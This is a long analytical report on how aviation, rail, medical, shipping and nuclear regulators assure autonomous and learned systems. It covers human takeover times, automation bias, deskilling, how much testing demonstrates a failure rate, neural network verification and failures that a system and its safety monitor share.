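Long plans are harder still to check. A robot might move ten drums, each by a safe route, and leave them blocking the only exit. A monitor that checks each movement would not detect the problem until the exit was blocked. If there is time, the operator can first run the whole plan in a simulated copy of the store. Adelard recognises this option but still expects fully autonomous AI to be limited to uses with no safety significance, or to places where outside constraints keep all its behaviour safe.

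Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion report, rates risk partly by how hard failures are to detect. An AI system with a minor effect on safety ranks as low risk if its failures are detectable and medium risk if they are not. Wrong but plausible answers are a particular problem because both monitors and people may miss them. The report recommends trying AI with limited control before full autonomy, and judges that the nuclear industry is still early in the first of three phases, in which researchers identify the gaps. These are proposals to ONR, which has not made them requirements.

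### Driverless trucks in Western Australia

Mining companies have used driverless machines on a far larger scale. Rio Tinto began testing driverless haul trucks in Western Australia in 2008, and hundreds now work in the state's iron-ore mines. A loaded truck can weigh several hundred tonnes, so a collision with a car could easily be fatal.

Western Australia's legal duty is similar to Britain's. Its Work Health and Safety Act 2020 requires companies to eliminate or minimise risks so far as is reasonably practicable. The state's 2015 code of practice for mobile autonomous mining gives more detailed advice, but it is not binding, and companies may use other methods that are at least as safe.

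The trucks use satellite positioning to follow mapped roads inside an area that the mine closes to ordinary traffic, much as a driverless metro keeps people off the track. Crewed vehicles that enter carry equipment that reports their positions to the control system, so the trucks do not have to recognise every kind of vehicle by sight. The trucks also detect obstacles with sensors, and they stop if they lose contact with the control system.

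In its first ten years of using these trucks, Rio Tinto reported no injuries attributed to them. Other mines have had accidents. In August 2014, a driverless truck and a crewed water cart collided at an intersection, and the cart's driver suffered minor injuries. In early 2019, one driverless truck reversed into another at the Christmas Creek mine, and two more collided at the Jimblebar mine after heavy rain. A truck's safe stopping distance depends on the grip of the road, as it does for the robot on a wet floor.

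This is fairly strong evidence that restricted areas, tracked vehicles and automatic stops can prevent most serious accidents. It is harder to tell how much safer the trucks are than trucks with human drivers, because the mines introduced new traffic controls at the same time. The record is also little evidence about trained vision systems, since the trucks rely mainly on maps and positioning. A mine can usually send a mechanic to a stopped truck, whereas a nuclear operator may have to expose someone to radiation to reach a robot.

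## Can a human supervisor give the protection that the rules count on?

All five sectors rely on people to notice when a machine goes wrong and to step in. Radiologists read the images that software has sorted, pilots supervise systems at EASA's level 2, and the master of a crewless ship should be able to intervene from shore. Supervisors can do this reasonably well if they have enough time and an independent way to check the machine, but in many supervisory jobs they have neither.

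### The work that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers of process plants and flight decks automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then handle the rare, difficult cases without the practice that the easy ones used to provide. After years of watching a computer bring a plant to a new setting, an operator who once did it smoothly may overshoot and correct repeatedly, like a beginner.

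The operator also knows less about what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency does not have that time.

People are also bad at watching for rare events. Experiments from 1950 onwards showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. If a company installed the computer because it makes faster and better decisions than people, the operator cannot check those decisions in real time.

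Bainbridge argued from earlier studies of machines that followed fixed rules. Leach (2026), of Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), argues in *Optimising human/AI performance by integrating human factors into the design and operation* that AI is harder to supervise because people cannot easily learn to predict its behaviour. Leach also points out that AI may change after deployment. Some learned components stay fixed in service, but even a fixed neural network can still surprise its supervisor.

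### How long it takes to take over

Drivers in automated cars, who are already at the controls and can see the road, usually take over within seconds. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. On highly automated inland vessels, by contrast, the first experiments suggest takeover times of more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios, according to *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025).

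A supervisor who is doing something else needs longer to take over. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 people qualified to captain merchant ships. They used ordinary ships as a stand-in for autonomous ones, because junior officers run the bridge until they call the captain for help. In their most stressful emergencies, respondents reported taking an average of 3.1 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation, and having 8.1 minutes available. More experienced respondents were no faster. Some said they could need as long as ten minutes in an emergency, so the averages do not show that everyone would arrive in time.

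These times come from memory and include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a console ashore would not have to make. However, that operator would also have no junior officer to explain the problem. The captains rated the officer's handover effective in 27 of 37 stressful cases, but rated the bridge's alarms and messages effective in only 18.

### A time budget

Supervision can work only if there is enough time before an accident for the machine to detect the hazard and raise an alarm, for the operator to understand the situation and choose an action, and for the machine to carry out that action.

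Suppose a ship travelling at 12 knots detects a stationary fishing boat 1.5 kilometres ahead. It will reach the boat in about 243 seconds. Now suppose a drone flying at 30 metres per second detects a light aircraft at the same distance, approaching head-on at 50 metres per second. They will meet in about 19 seconds. The remaining figures are also invented, but the operator's times for the ship roughly match the evidence above.

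| Time in seconds | Ship, operator at the console | Ship, operator called from elsewhere | Drone, operator at the console |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine detects the hazard | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Machine raises the alarm | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Operator grasps the situation and decides | 30 | 180 | 10 |
| Machine responds | 90 | 90 | 8 |
| Total needed | 135 | 285 | 21 |
| Time before collision | 243 | 243 | 19 |
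| Result | 108 to spare | 42 too late | 2 too late |

The drone's operator would have to decide in less than eight seconds. Many car drivers react that fast, but someone who monitors several drones, as Part 108 would allow, must first work out which one has the problem. If the drone descends as soon as it detects the aircraft, without waiting for the operator, it needs only ten seconds.

An automatic response can also give the operator more time. If the ship starts slowing when it detects the boat, and takes three minutes to drop to 4 knots, it reaches the boat after nearly nine minutes instead of four. An operator called from elsewhere could then steer round the boat, even if the ship took three times as long to turn at low speed.

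All of this assumes the machine detects the hazard. If it doesn't, no alarm sounds, and the operator has to spot the boat on a screen where nothing may have happened for hours.

### One person, several machines

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested 32 gamers and navigators in a simulator. Each participant dealt with one event that the automation detected and one that they had to detect themselves. The researchers varied the number of vessels (one or three), the time available (20 or 60 seconds), how long participants watched beforehand (5 or 30 minutes) and whether they had decision-support software.

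Participants performed worse when they supervised three vessels, when they had less time, and when they worked without the software. The longer watch affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. The effect on performance is milder than Bainbridge's account might suggest, but 30 minutes is short compared with a working shift. Neither the gamers nor the navigators did better overall.

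Several machines may also need help at once. Suppose each ship calls its operator once every ten hours on average, and each call takes about 15 minutes. If the calls are independent, an operator with three ships will be busy helping another ship when about one call in 20 comes in. With ten ships, the figure is about one in five. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a storm or a faulty software update could make all ten ships call together.

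### When the machine gives wrong advice

Extra time doesn't help if the supervisor accepts a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence on this. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Real products make mistakes much less often. The experiment also compared wrong advice with correct advice, so it does not show how the same radiologists would have done alone.

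A smaller study did include that comparison. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as reassurance. The researchers chose an unusually high share of cases that the AI got wrong, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

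Training may not prevent this. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI could consult a language model on six written cases. One group received advice with serious errors in three cases, and the other error-free advice. Diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower with the erroneous advice, according to KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026). That summary describes the comparison group as unassisted, but those doctors received the error-free advice. No untrained doctors took part, so the training may still have reduced the effect.

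Clinicians differ in how much they defer to AI. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied much more on their own judgement. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. A second person checking the first may therefore help less than expected, unless the second person reaches a conclusion before learning the first one's answer.

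### Do people lose their skills?

Evidence on the loss of practice is more mixed. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths in the bowel during an examination. It compared examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the introduction and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

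The fall was probably not due to chance, but AI may not have caused it. Doctors and patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods. The centres also did many more examinations in the second period, after Poland suspended a screening programme and freed capacity for patients on waiting lists. Centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which can happen when unusually high rates return to normal. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

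A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least five millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
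| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's performance afterwards was significantly different from its performance before. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, likewise calls that study's results reassuring.

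The Norwegian trial is the better test because it was prospective and followed the same doctors for longer. But its results for experienced doctors don't rule out a fall of roughly five percentage points, which would be almost as large as the Polish effect. These doctors also continued to perform every examination themselves. A ship's master who hardly ever steers could lose much more skill, and the colonoscopy studies provide little evidence about that.

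### What regulators ask for

Nuclear regulators have the clearest rule on response time. Under ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors, safety systems should start automatically when a fault develops quickly, typically in less than 30 minutes, so that staff do not have to act for about the first 30 minutes. For later actions, the company running the plant has to calculate how much time is available and show, through task analysis, simulation or observation, that staff need less. This approach applies the time budget described above, with a generous allowance for the human step.

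ONR counts the 30 minutes from when staff receive an indication of the fault, whereas an association of western European nuclear regulators counts them from the fault itself. Under ONR's approach, a delay in the alarm therefore does not count towards the 30 minutes. The operator of a simpler facility can argue that a shorter period is enough. ONR is revising the underlying principles and expects to publish the final version in December 2026, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

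ONR also says that staff should be able to start a safety system but not cancel its correct action. This protects the plant from a confused operator, but it requires a system that engineers can trust to act correctly. Such a system is much easier to build for a reactor shutdown than for a ship in traffic.

Remote operation needs an automatic fallback for the period before the operator is ready. Experts in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describe a procedure in which the vehicle alerts the remote operator while already moving to a safer state, and the operator takes over once it gets there. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, studied remotely controlled inland ships and concluded that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless there is a reliable fallback for a lost connection.

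Rules on staffing are less definite. The MASS Code leaves the number of ships per master to the flag state, and Britain's CAA requires a separate application from operators who want to fly several drones at once. Case-by-case decisions make sense because ten ships in open ocean may need less attention than two in a harbour. But the regulator then needs evidence about workload at the busiest moments, when several machines may need help at once, as well as on average.

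Training can restore some of the missing practice. The European nuclear regulators want staff to rehearse any early actions regularly in a full simulator. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or using simulators where that is impractical. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should also cover general strategies. Operators of the most reliable machines may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work.

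Better displays can shorten the time an operator needs to understand the problem. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it.

British railways have a broader set of voluntary principles. Leach, McCulloch and Arnes (2026), in *Human factors principles for the design and operation of artificial intelligence (AI)*, drew on 187 papers, mostly about cars, healthcare and aviation, and on interviews with experts. The seven principles are:

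1. **User empowerment.** Divide tasks and workload to suit people's strengths and limitations.
2. **Ongoing capability development.** Keep staff competent as the AI takes on more work.
3. **Collaborative human-AI teamwork.** Design the AI as an active teammate.
4. **Transparency and explainability.** Give users what they need to understand the AI and intervene.
5. **Calibrated trust.** Help users rely on the AI neither too much nor too little.
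6. **Ethical awareness.** Respect social and cultural norms.
7. **Proactive organisational readiness.** Prepare the organisation and its staff before introducing AI.

The second and fifth principles address loss of skill and over-reliance. For someone supervising driverless trains from a control room, they might mean regular simulator sessions that include false alarms and missed obstacles. But the principles set no reaction times, staffing limits or pass marks, so two railways could follow them and provide very different protection. Leach and colleagues call them an initial contribution and want to test them in real railway uses.

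### Where a supervisor helps

People working with AI often do better than people alone when the task is narrow and they can easily check each suggestion. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms. Sánchez also cites a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients in which AI raised the share with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The doctor can check a suggestion in a moment by looking at the area the software marks.

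Checking a diagnosis is harder. In a trial with 50 doctors, the median score on complex written cases was 76% with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the doctors could not tell when to accept its advice, because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trial did not test this explanation, but it does suggest that putting a person in charge of a more accurate system can make the result worse than the system's alone.

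Supervisors are also useful when a problem develops slowly. Bainbridge considered manual shutdown workable if the process can safely wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Supervisors can also deal with events that designers left out. When Wróbel and colleagues asked captains why their officers usually called them to the bridge, none mentioned fire until asked about the most stressful call. A designer who relied on the first answers would have left fire off the list, but a person on board would still have responded to it.

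Some supervision does not require a quick response. Leach describes a hypothetical station camera system that keeps flagging people in hooded tops as likely trespassers. A safety officer notices the pattern and reports it, and engineers correct the system. But staff may not notice such patterns without help. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone tested it independently. According to Sánchez, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in a later test on 38,455 hospital stays, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so the failure became clear only after someone collected the results across patients.

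## How much testing would show that a learned component is safe enough?

When supervisors cannot reliably catch a machine's mistakes, regulators need evidence that it makes few of them. Testing can show that a machine meets a moderate limit on its failure rate. Testing alone would take centuries to show that it meets the limits regulators set for the most dangerous failures, so developers have to rely partly on other evidence.

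### What failure-free hours prove

Suppose a component fails at a constant rate of r per hour, and each hour of testing is independent and representative of real use. The chance of no failure in n hours is then e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). After n hours without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a component with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. SORA's 3,000 flight hours for a rate of one per 1,000 hours follow the same rule.

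| Target | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 machines running all year |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 30 hours |
| One in ten million hours | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342 years |

The last two are the targets that European rail law sets for electronic functions. If one machine fails during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the 3.4 years become 5.4.

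Two papers from the early 1990s established this limit for ordinary software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) concludes that an observer who knows only that a program has run for some period without failing should expect just an even chance that it will run for as long again.

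Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less, because the frequent ones show up first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a command and control system in which, after 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. They still did not consider extreme targets, such as one failure in a billion hours, unreasonable. At that rate, a critical system would have about a 10% chance of failing once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

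Aviation avoids the problem for conventional software by not measuring its failure rate. Numerical targets apply to hardware, while software must come from a sufficiently rigorous development process (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*). The results have been good. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), the rate of fatal airline accidents is within a factor of 10 to 100 of one in a billion. But much of that process does not work for a trained network. According to the same paper, engineers in practice often just evaluate the network on data they kept out of training, so the statistical limit matters more for learned components than for conventional software.

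### When the model or its surroundings change

The 3/n rule assumes that nothing changes during the test so, strictly, the count of hours starts again with each retrained version. A fleet of 1,000 machines accumulates 730,000 hours a month. If the maker released a new version every month, the evidence for each one could not support a failure rate lower than about one in 240,000 hours, however many years the fleet had been running.

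Discarding all the old hours is too harsh if the new version is very probably no worse. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated what such evidence is worth for self-driving cars. In their example, a first version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough, together with strong earlier evidence, to claim with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. The company then wants to make the same claim for a second version:

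| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the assessor had strong independent reasons to trust the first version but has only a doubtful comparison to support the second. The same figures apply if the company moves an unchanged car to a new city.

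A thousand machines running for an hour may also provide much less evidence than a thousand independent hours of testing, since they run the same software and may all be working in the same mild weather. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined how confidence changes when an assessor has some doubt that test results are independent. As failure-free results accumulate, confidence first rises and then falls, because a very long run without failures starts to look like a result of easy conditions. They also warn that their basic method applies only between significant software updates or changes of environment.

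### Counting earlier evidence

Bayesian methods can shorten testing by including what the assessor knew before it began, such as proofs about the safety systems or the record of similar products. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for a limited statement, for example 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. They then make the least favourable assumptions that fit the statement. If testing produces no failures, their result is approximately

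n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε),

where n is the distance or time needed for 95% confidence, p is the highest acceptable failure rate, ε is the much lower rate that the developers aimed for, and θ is the assessor's initial confidence that they achieved it.

The death rate for human drivers is about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Without prior evidence, the usual calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 69 million, and one who starts with 10% needs 476 million.

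The formula also works for hours. If the assessor is 90% confident that a component is 100 times better than required, the fleet of 1,000 machines can demonstrate a failure rate of one in ten million hours in about ten months. Demonstrating one in a billion hours would still take 86 years. At 95% initial confidence, the formula gives zero test hours, because the assessor already believes the claim strongly enough.

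The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the initial confidence is justified. Littlewood and Strigini show how slowly confidence grows with a good record. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give a 90% chance. But "success" here means that the product met the extreme target, and the developer could only confirm that with the enormous service record that the method was supposed to replace.

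A single failure can also greatly increase the amount of testing needed. Salako and Muhammad studied a classifier that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. Some logs record that it failed but not which kind of failure occurred. An assessor who treats the two kinds as one may conclude that a modest number of further successes would restore confidence. In one comparison, an assessor who distinguished them needed about 1,000 times as many successes. With weaker initial evidence, no number of successes was enough.

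### Scenarios and simulation

Most operating hours are uneventful, so testers can save time by concentrating on the difficult moments. In the earlier railway example, an obstacle appears once every 10,000 hours, so the detector could miss one in 1,000 and still meet the looser target. Testers can demonstrate this with 3,000 independent, representative obstacle scenarios and no misses, instead of 30 million hours of operation. For a target of one miss in a billion hours, they need 300,000 scenarios, which is probably practical only in simulation.

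Butler and Finelli found the same advantage for systems that rarely have to act. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard takes 16 days for a program that receives one input a month and over a million years for one that receives ten inputs a second. They add that someone must work out the right answer for each test, which may take longer than running it.

This reduction in testing depends on knowing how often each situation occurs and on leaving none out. If engineers overlook a kind of obstacle that appears once in a million hours, and the detector always misses it, that obstacle alone will put the train at ten times the looser target. The simulator must also be realistic. If one real obstacle in 10,000 appears in a type of glare that the simulator does not reproduce, even 300,000 simulated tests without a miss cannot show that the real miss rate is below one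 in 10,000.

By 2020, the self-driving car company Waymo had simulated more than ten billion miles and driven more than 20 million on real roads. Zhao and colleagues expected developers to rely increasingly on both. The real miles are especially useful for checking the simulator.

### What engineers can prove about a network

A formal proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which no test can. Researchers compare their proof tools in an annual competition, and 13 tools took part in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The previous year's ranking had seven, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. Each of the 3,618 problems in 2026 gave the tools a network, a property and a time limit. The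 networks differed greatly in size:

| Network's task | Adjustable parameters | Inputs | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Image recognition with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| Image recognition, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| Image recognition, VGG16 | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 |

The largest of these networks is big enough for practical work with images. However, the property to be proved for an image network is typically that small changes to the pixels of one particular picture do not change the answer. Proving this for 200 pictures does not prove it for the next one. Verifying a network that detects runways from camera images would require a proof that it finds every runway in its operational design domain, and nobody can define "runway" in terms of pixels.

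Proofs are more useful when a component has few inputs and engineers can state the right behaviour. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that a network behaves safely. In one example, a simulated rocket lander's network, which has nine inputs and 100 neurons in its hidden layers, must not make a dangerous tilt worse. That probability still depends on how often engineers assume each input will occur.

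*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach for aircraft collision avoidance. A table already lists the right manoeuvres, but it is too large for current aircraft computers. The researchers train a network to reproduce the table, then check the network against every entry. They store the entries it gets wrong, at most 3% in their best designs, in a smaller table that overrides the network. The combination is correct at every point in the original table, but this is not guaranteed between those points. The researchers tested simplified systems with tables up to 10,000 times smaller than the full ones. This method does not work for a runway camera because no table lists the right answer for every possible picture.

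The proof tools can contain mistakes too, so the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards only ten for a right one. A team at Stony Brook University used an AI coding assistant to build Vibecheck, the tool that came second, in two months. Such assistants may make proof tools much cheaper to develop, but a regulator would want a separate check on the tools' results. Many of the methods also assume exact arithmetic, but real processors round numbers, so a borderline result may not hold on the computer that goes into service.

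### A monitor and the failures it shares

An independent safety monitor lets engineers accept a less reliable detector, because both must fail before harm occurs. Suppose the detector fails once in 1,000 demands and the monitor once in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in ten million demands. In general, though, the probability of a joint failure is

P(detector fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the detector has failed).

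The second factor can be far higher than the monitor's average failure rate. If 1% of the detector's failures also defeat the monitor, perhaps because thick fog affects both sensors, the pair fails about once in 100,000 demands:

| Share of detector failures that also defeat the monitor | Joint failures |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent) | One in ten million |
| 0.1% | One in a million |
| 1% | One in 100,000 |
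| 10% | One in 10,000 |

In the last row, every failure of the monitor coincides with a failure of the detector. The monitor still makes the system ten times safer than the detector alone, but assuming independence overstates the system's safety by a factor of 1,000.

Testing cannot easily establish what share of the detector's failures the monitor misses. To show with 95% confidence that the share is below 1%, engineers need about 300 detector failures, all caught by the monitor. If the detector fails once per 1,000 demands, that takes around 300,000 demands. To show that the share is below 0.01%, they need 30,000 detector failures and therefore 30 million demands, as many as they would need to test the detector and monitor together.

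Butler and Finelli made this argument about systems that run several versions of a program and compare the outputs. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, so engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently, which would make joint failures 1,000 times rarer than they are. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every version, even if the programmers never spoke to one another.

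Engineers can make independence more plausible by giving the monitor a different type of sensor and a much simpler task. If the monitor is simple enough, they can instead estimate the chance that it contains any relevant fault, since a faultless monitor cannot share a failure. If that chance is one in 1,000, and the uncertainty about one part is independent of the uncertainty about the other, the pair in the example would fail at most once in a million demands. A missing requirement counts as a fault, so a laser scanner that cannot detect a dangerous puddle is faulty even if engineers have proved its program correct.

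### Putting a number on a learned component

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy, far short of what railways require of their most critical functions. The gap is real, but the two measures are not directly comparable, because accuracy is the share of answers that are correct and the railway targets are set in failures per hour.

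Pai shows how to connect them, using a camera system that warns pilots when they are taxiing toward a "No Entry" sign. The pilots should also see the sign themselves, so a malfunction counts as minor. After dividing the permitted risk among the system's parts, Pai allows the learned component to miss a sign in two of every 10,000 taxi operations. The network examines 12 pictures as the aircraft approaches, and ordinary software reports a sign if the network finds it in at least six.

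If the network misses the sign in 10% of pictures, and the misses are independent, it will miss seven or more of the 12 about once in 20,000 approaches. A mediocre network could therefore meet the target comfortably, since the highest miss rate allowed is about 12.4%. Pai uses half the difference between 10% and 12.4% as the permitted error in the estimated miss rate, and calculates that engineers need 26,393 independent sample pictures.

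But Pai acknowledges that successive pictures of the same sign are not independent. Suppose 1% of signs are faded, and the network misses these in all 12 pictures but never misses any others. Its miss rate per picture is only 1%, but it misses 50 times as many signs as the target allows. Pai therefore uses independence only to set the requirements, and expects engineers to verify them with realistic sequences. By the 3/n rule, 15,000 independent, representative approaches with no missed signs would demonstrate the target directly. Testing that many is feasible because the target is modest. Pai's calculation also leaves out false alarms, which could teach pilots to ignore the warning.

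*Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) uses a limited number of trial landings to estimate the probability that a component controlling the whole landing will touch down safely. It keeps this estimate separate from the component's training. The probability covers a specified mix of starting conditions and disturbances, so a controller could score well overall and still perform poorly in a rare crosswind.

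*CUBICS* (2026) addresses this weakness by estimating a separate failure probability for each situation. It updates these estimates as data arrive, records their uncertainty and supplies the results to the safety case. Thousands of successes in easy conditions therefore can't hide a lack of evidence about difficult ones, but each situation needs enough data of its own. After 30 landings in snow without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate in snow is below about 10%, however many times the component has landed in sunshine.

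## Which principles recur across the sectors, and what do the rules leave out?

Regulators in all five sectors limit where a machine may operate, ask for more evidence when a failure would do more harm, and control later changes to it. Outside shipping, most of these requirements are legally binding. Regulators also agree that machines should have independent safeguards and that people should be able to understand their decisions, but mostly in documents that are not enforceable. In every sector, they pay little attention to several problems, such as how machines interact with one another.

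### Seven principles in five sectors

These are the strongest provisions on each point, with their legal force in December 2026. "Accepted means" is short for "acceptable means of compliance".

| | Aviation (EU) | Rail (Great Britain) | Medical devices (US) | Shipping (international) | Nuclear sites (Great Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Binding: authorisation for a stated drone operation | Binding: definition of the system before a significant change | Binding: intended use fixed at approval | Voluntary: envelope for the ship, design domain for each system | Binding: safety case for the stated use |
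| Evidence in proportion to harm | Accepted means: SORA's six levels | Binding: failure targets that depend on severity | Binding: routes to market that depend on risk | Voluntary: criteria agreed for each ship | Binding: risk reduced so far as is reasonably practicable |
| Responsible human | Binding: duties on operator and remote pilot | Binding, but on the company | Binding, but on the maker | Voluntary: one human master at all times | Binding, but on the licence holder |
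| Independent safeguards and fallback | Accepted means: containment | Binding in general terms: control every hazard | Guidance: consider letting users restore an earlier version | Voluntary: fallback state outside the envelope | Guidance: safety systems start automatically in fast faults |
| Control of changes | Binding for certified designs: approval of changes | Binding: independent assessment of significant changes | Binding: new submission for significant changes outside an approved plan | Voluntary: extra survey after a major modification | Binding: licence condition on modifications |
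| Records and incident reports | Binding: operators report safety occurrences | Binding: companies report accidents | Binding: makers report deaths and serious injuries | Binding: voyage data recorder; voluntary: logs of automated decisions | Binding: licence condition on incidents |
| Explainability | Guidance: explanations suited to the situation | Voluntary: one of RSSB's seven principles | No duty, but an exemption for some advisory software that clinicians can check | Voluntary: all decision-making processes | Voluntary: advice to keep components transparent |

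Most of the binding rules would apply equally to a machine with no autonomy. Nuclear licence conditions cover a robot, for example, because they cover everything on the site. Only the European drone regulation and the American law on change plans are both binding and aimed largely at this kind of technology, though makers can choose whether to submit a change plan.

The sectors agree on explainability only in wording. US medical device law comes closest to a binding rule, because it exempts some advisory software from regulation if a clinician can review the basis for its advice. This gives makers a reason to explain their software but doesn't oblige them to.

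Similar wording can also lead to different requirements. A trained camera system could provide explanations that satisfy EASA and still fail a strict reading of the MASS Code. The sectors differ on the role of the responsible human too. The Code calls for a human master at all times, whereas the FDA has authorised an eye-screening device that produces results without a clinician interpreting them.

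### How much of the agreement comes from IEC 61508?

Many of the five sectors copied their software rules from the same source, which makes their agreement on software less impressive. That source is IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. One of its major objectives is to help committees write standards for their own sectors, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, calls the result "intentional inheritance" and lists standards for railways, machinery and robots among those derived from it. CLEARSY's *The IEC Standard and its derivatives* adds one for the nuclear industry. Railway standards use the same safety integrity levels as IEC 61508. At the highest, level 4, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* puts the tolerable rate of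 hazardous failures for each function between one per billion hours and one per 100 million hours.

Sources disagree on whether the medical software standard, IEC 62304, is an adaptation of IEC 61508. The trade publication EE World lists it as one, while the software company itemis places it, like aviation's DO-178C, in a separate family with comparable principles. The dates support itemis on aviation, since the first version of DO-178 appeared in the early 1980s, well over a decade before IEC 61508.

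Aviation has in turn influenced other sectors. Hawkins and colleagues, whose York guidance covers all kinds of autonomous systems, based their description of a sound safety process partly on an aerospace standard. The agreement on assurance levels and step-by-step development therefore probably comes from two or three traditions rather than five. It is still some evidence in favour of these methods, because engineers in each sector have used them for decades and kept them.

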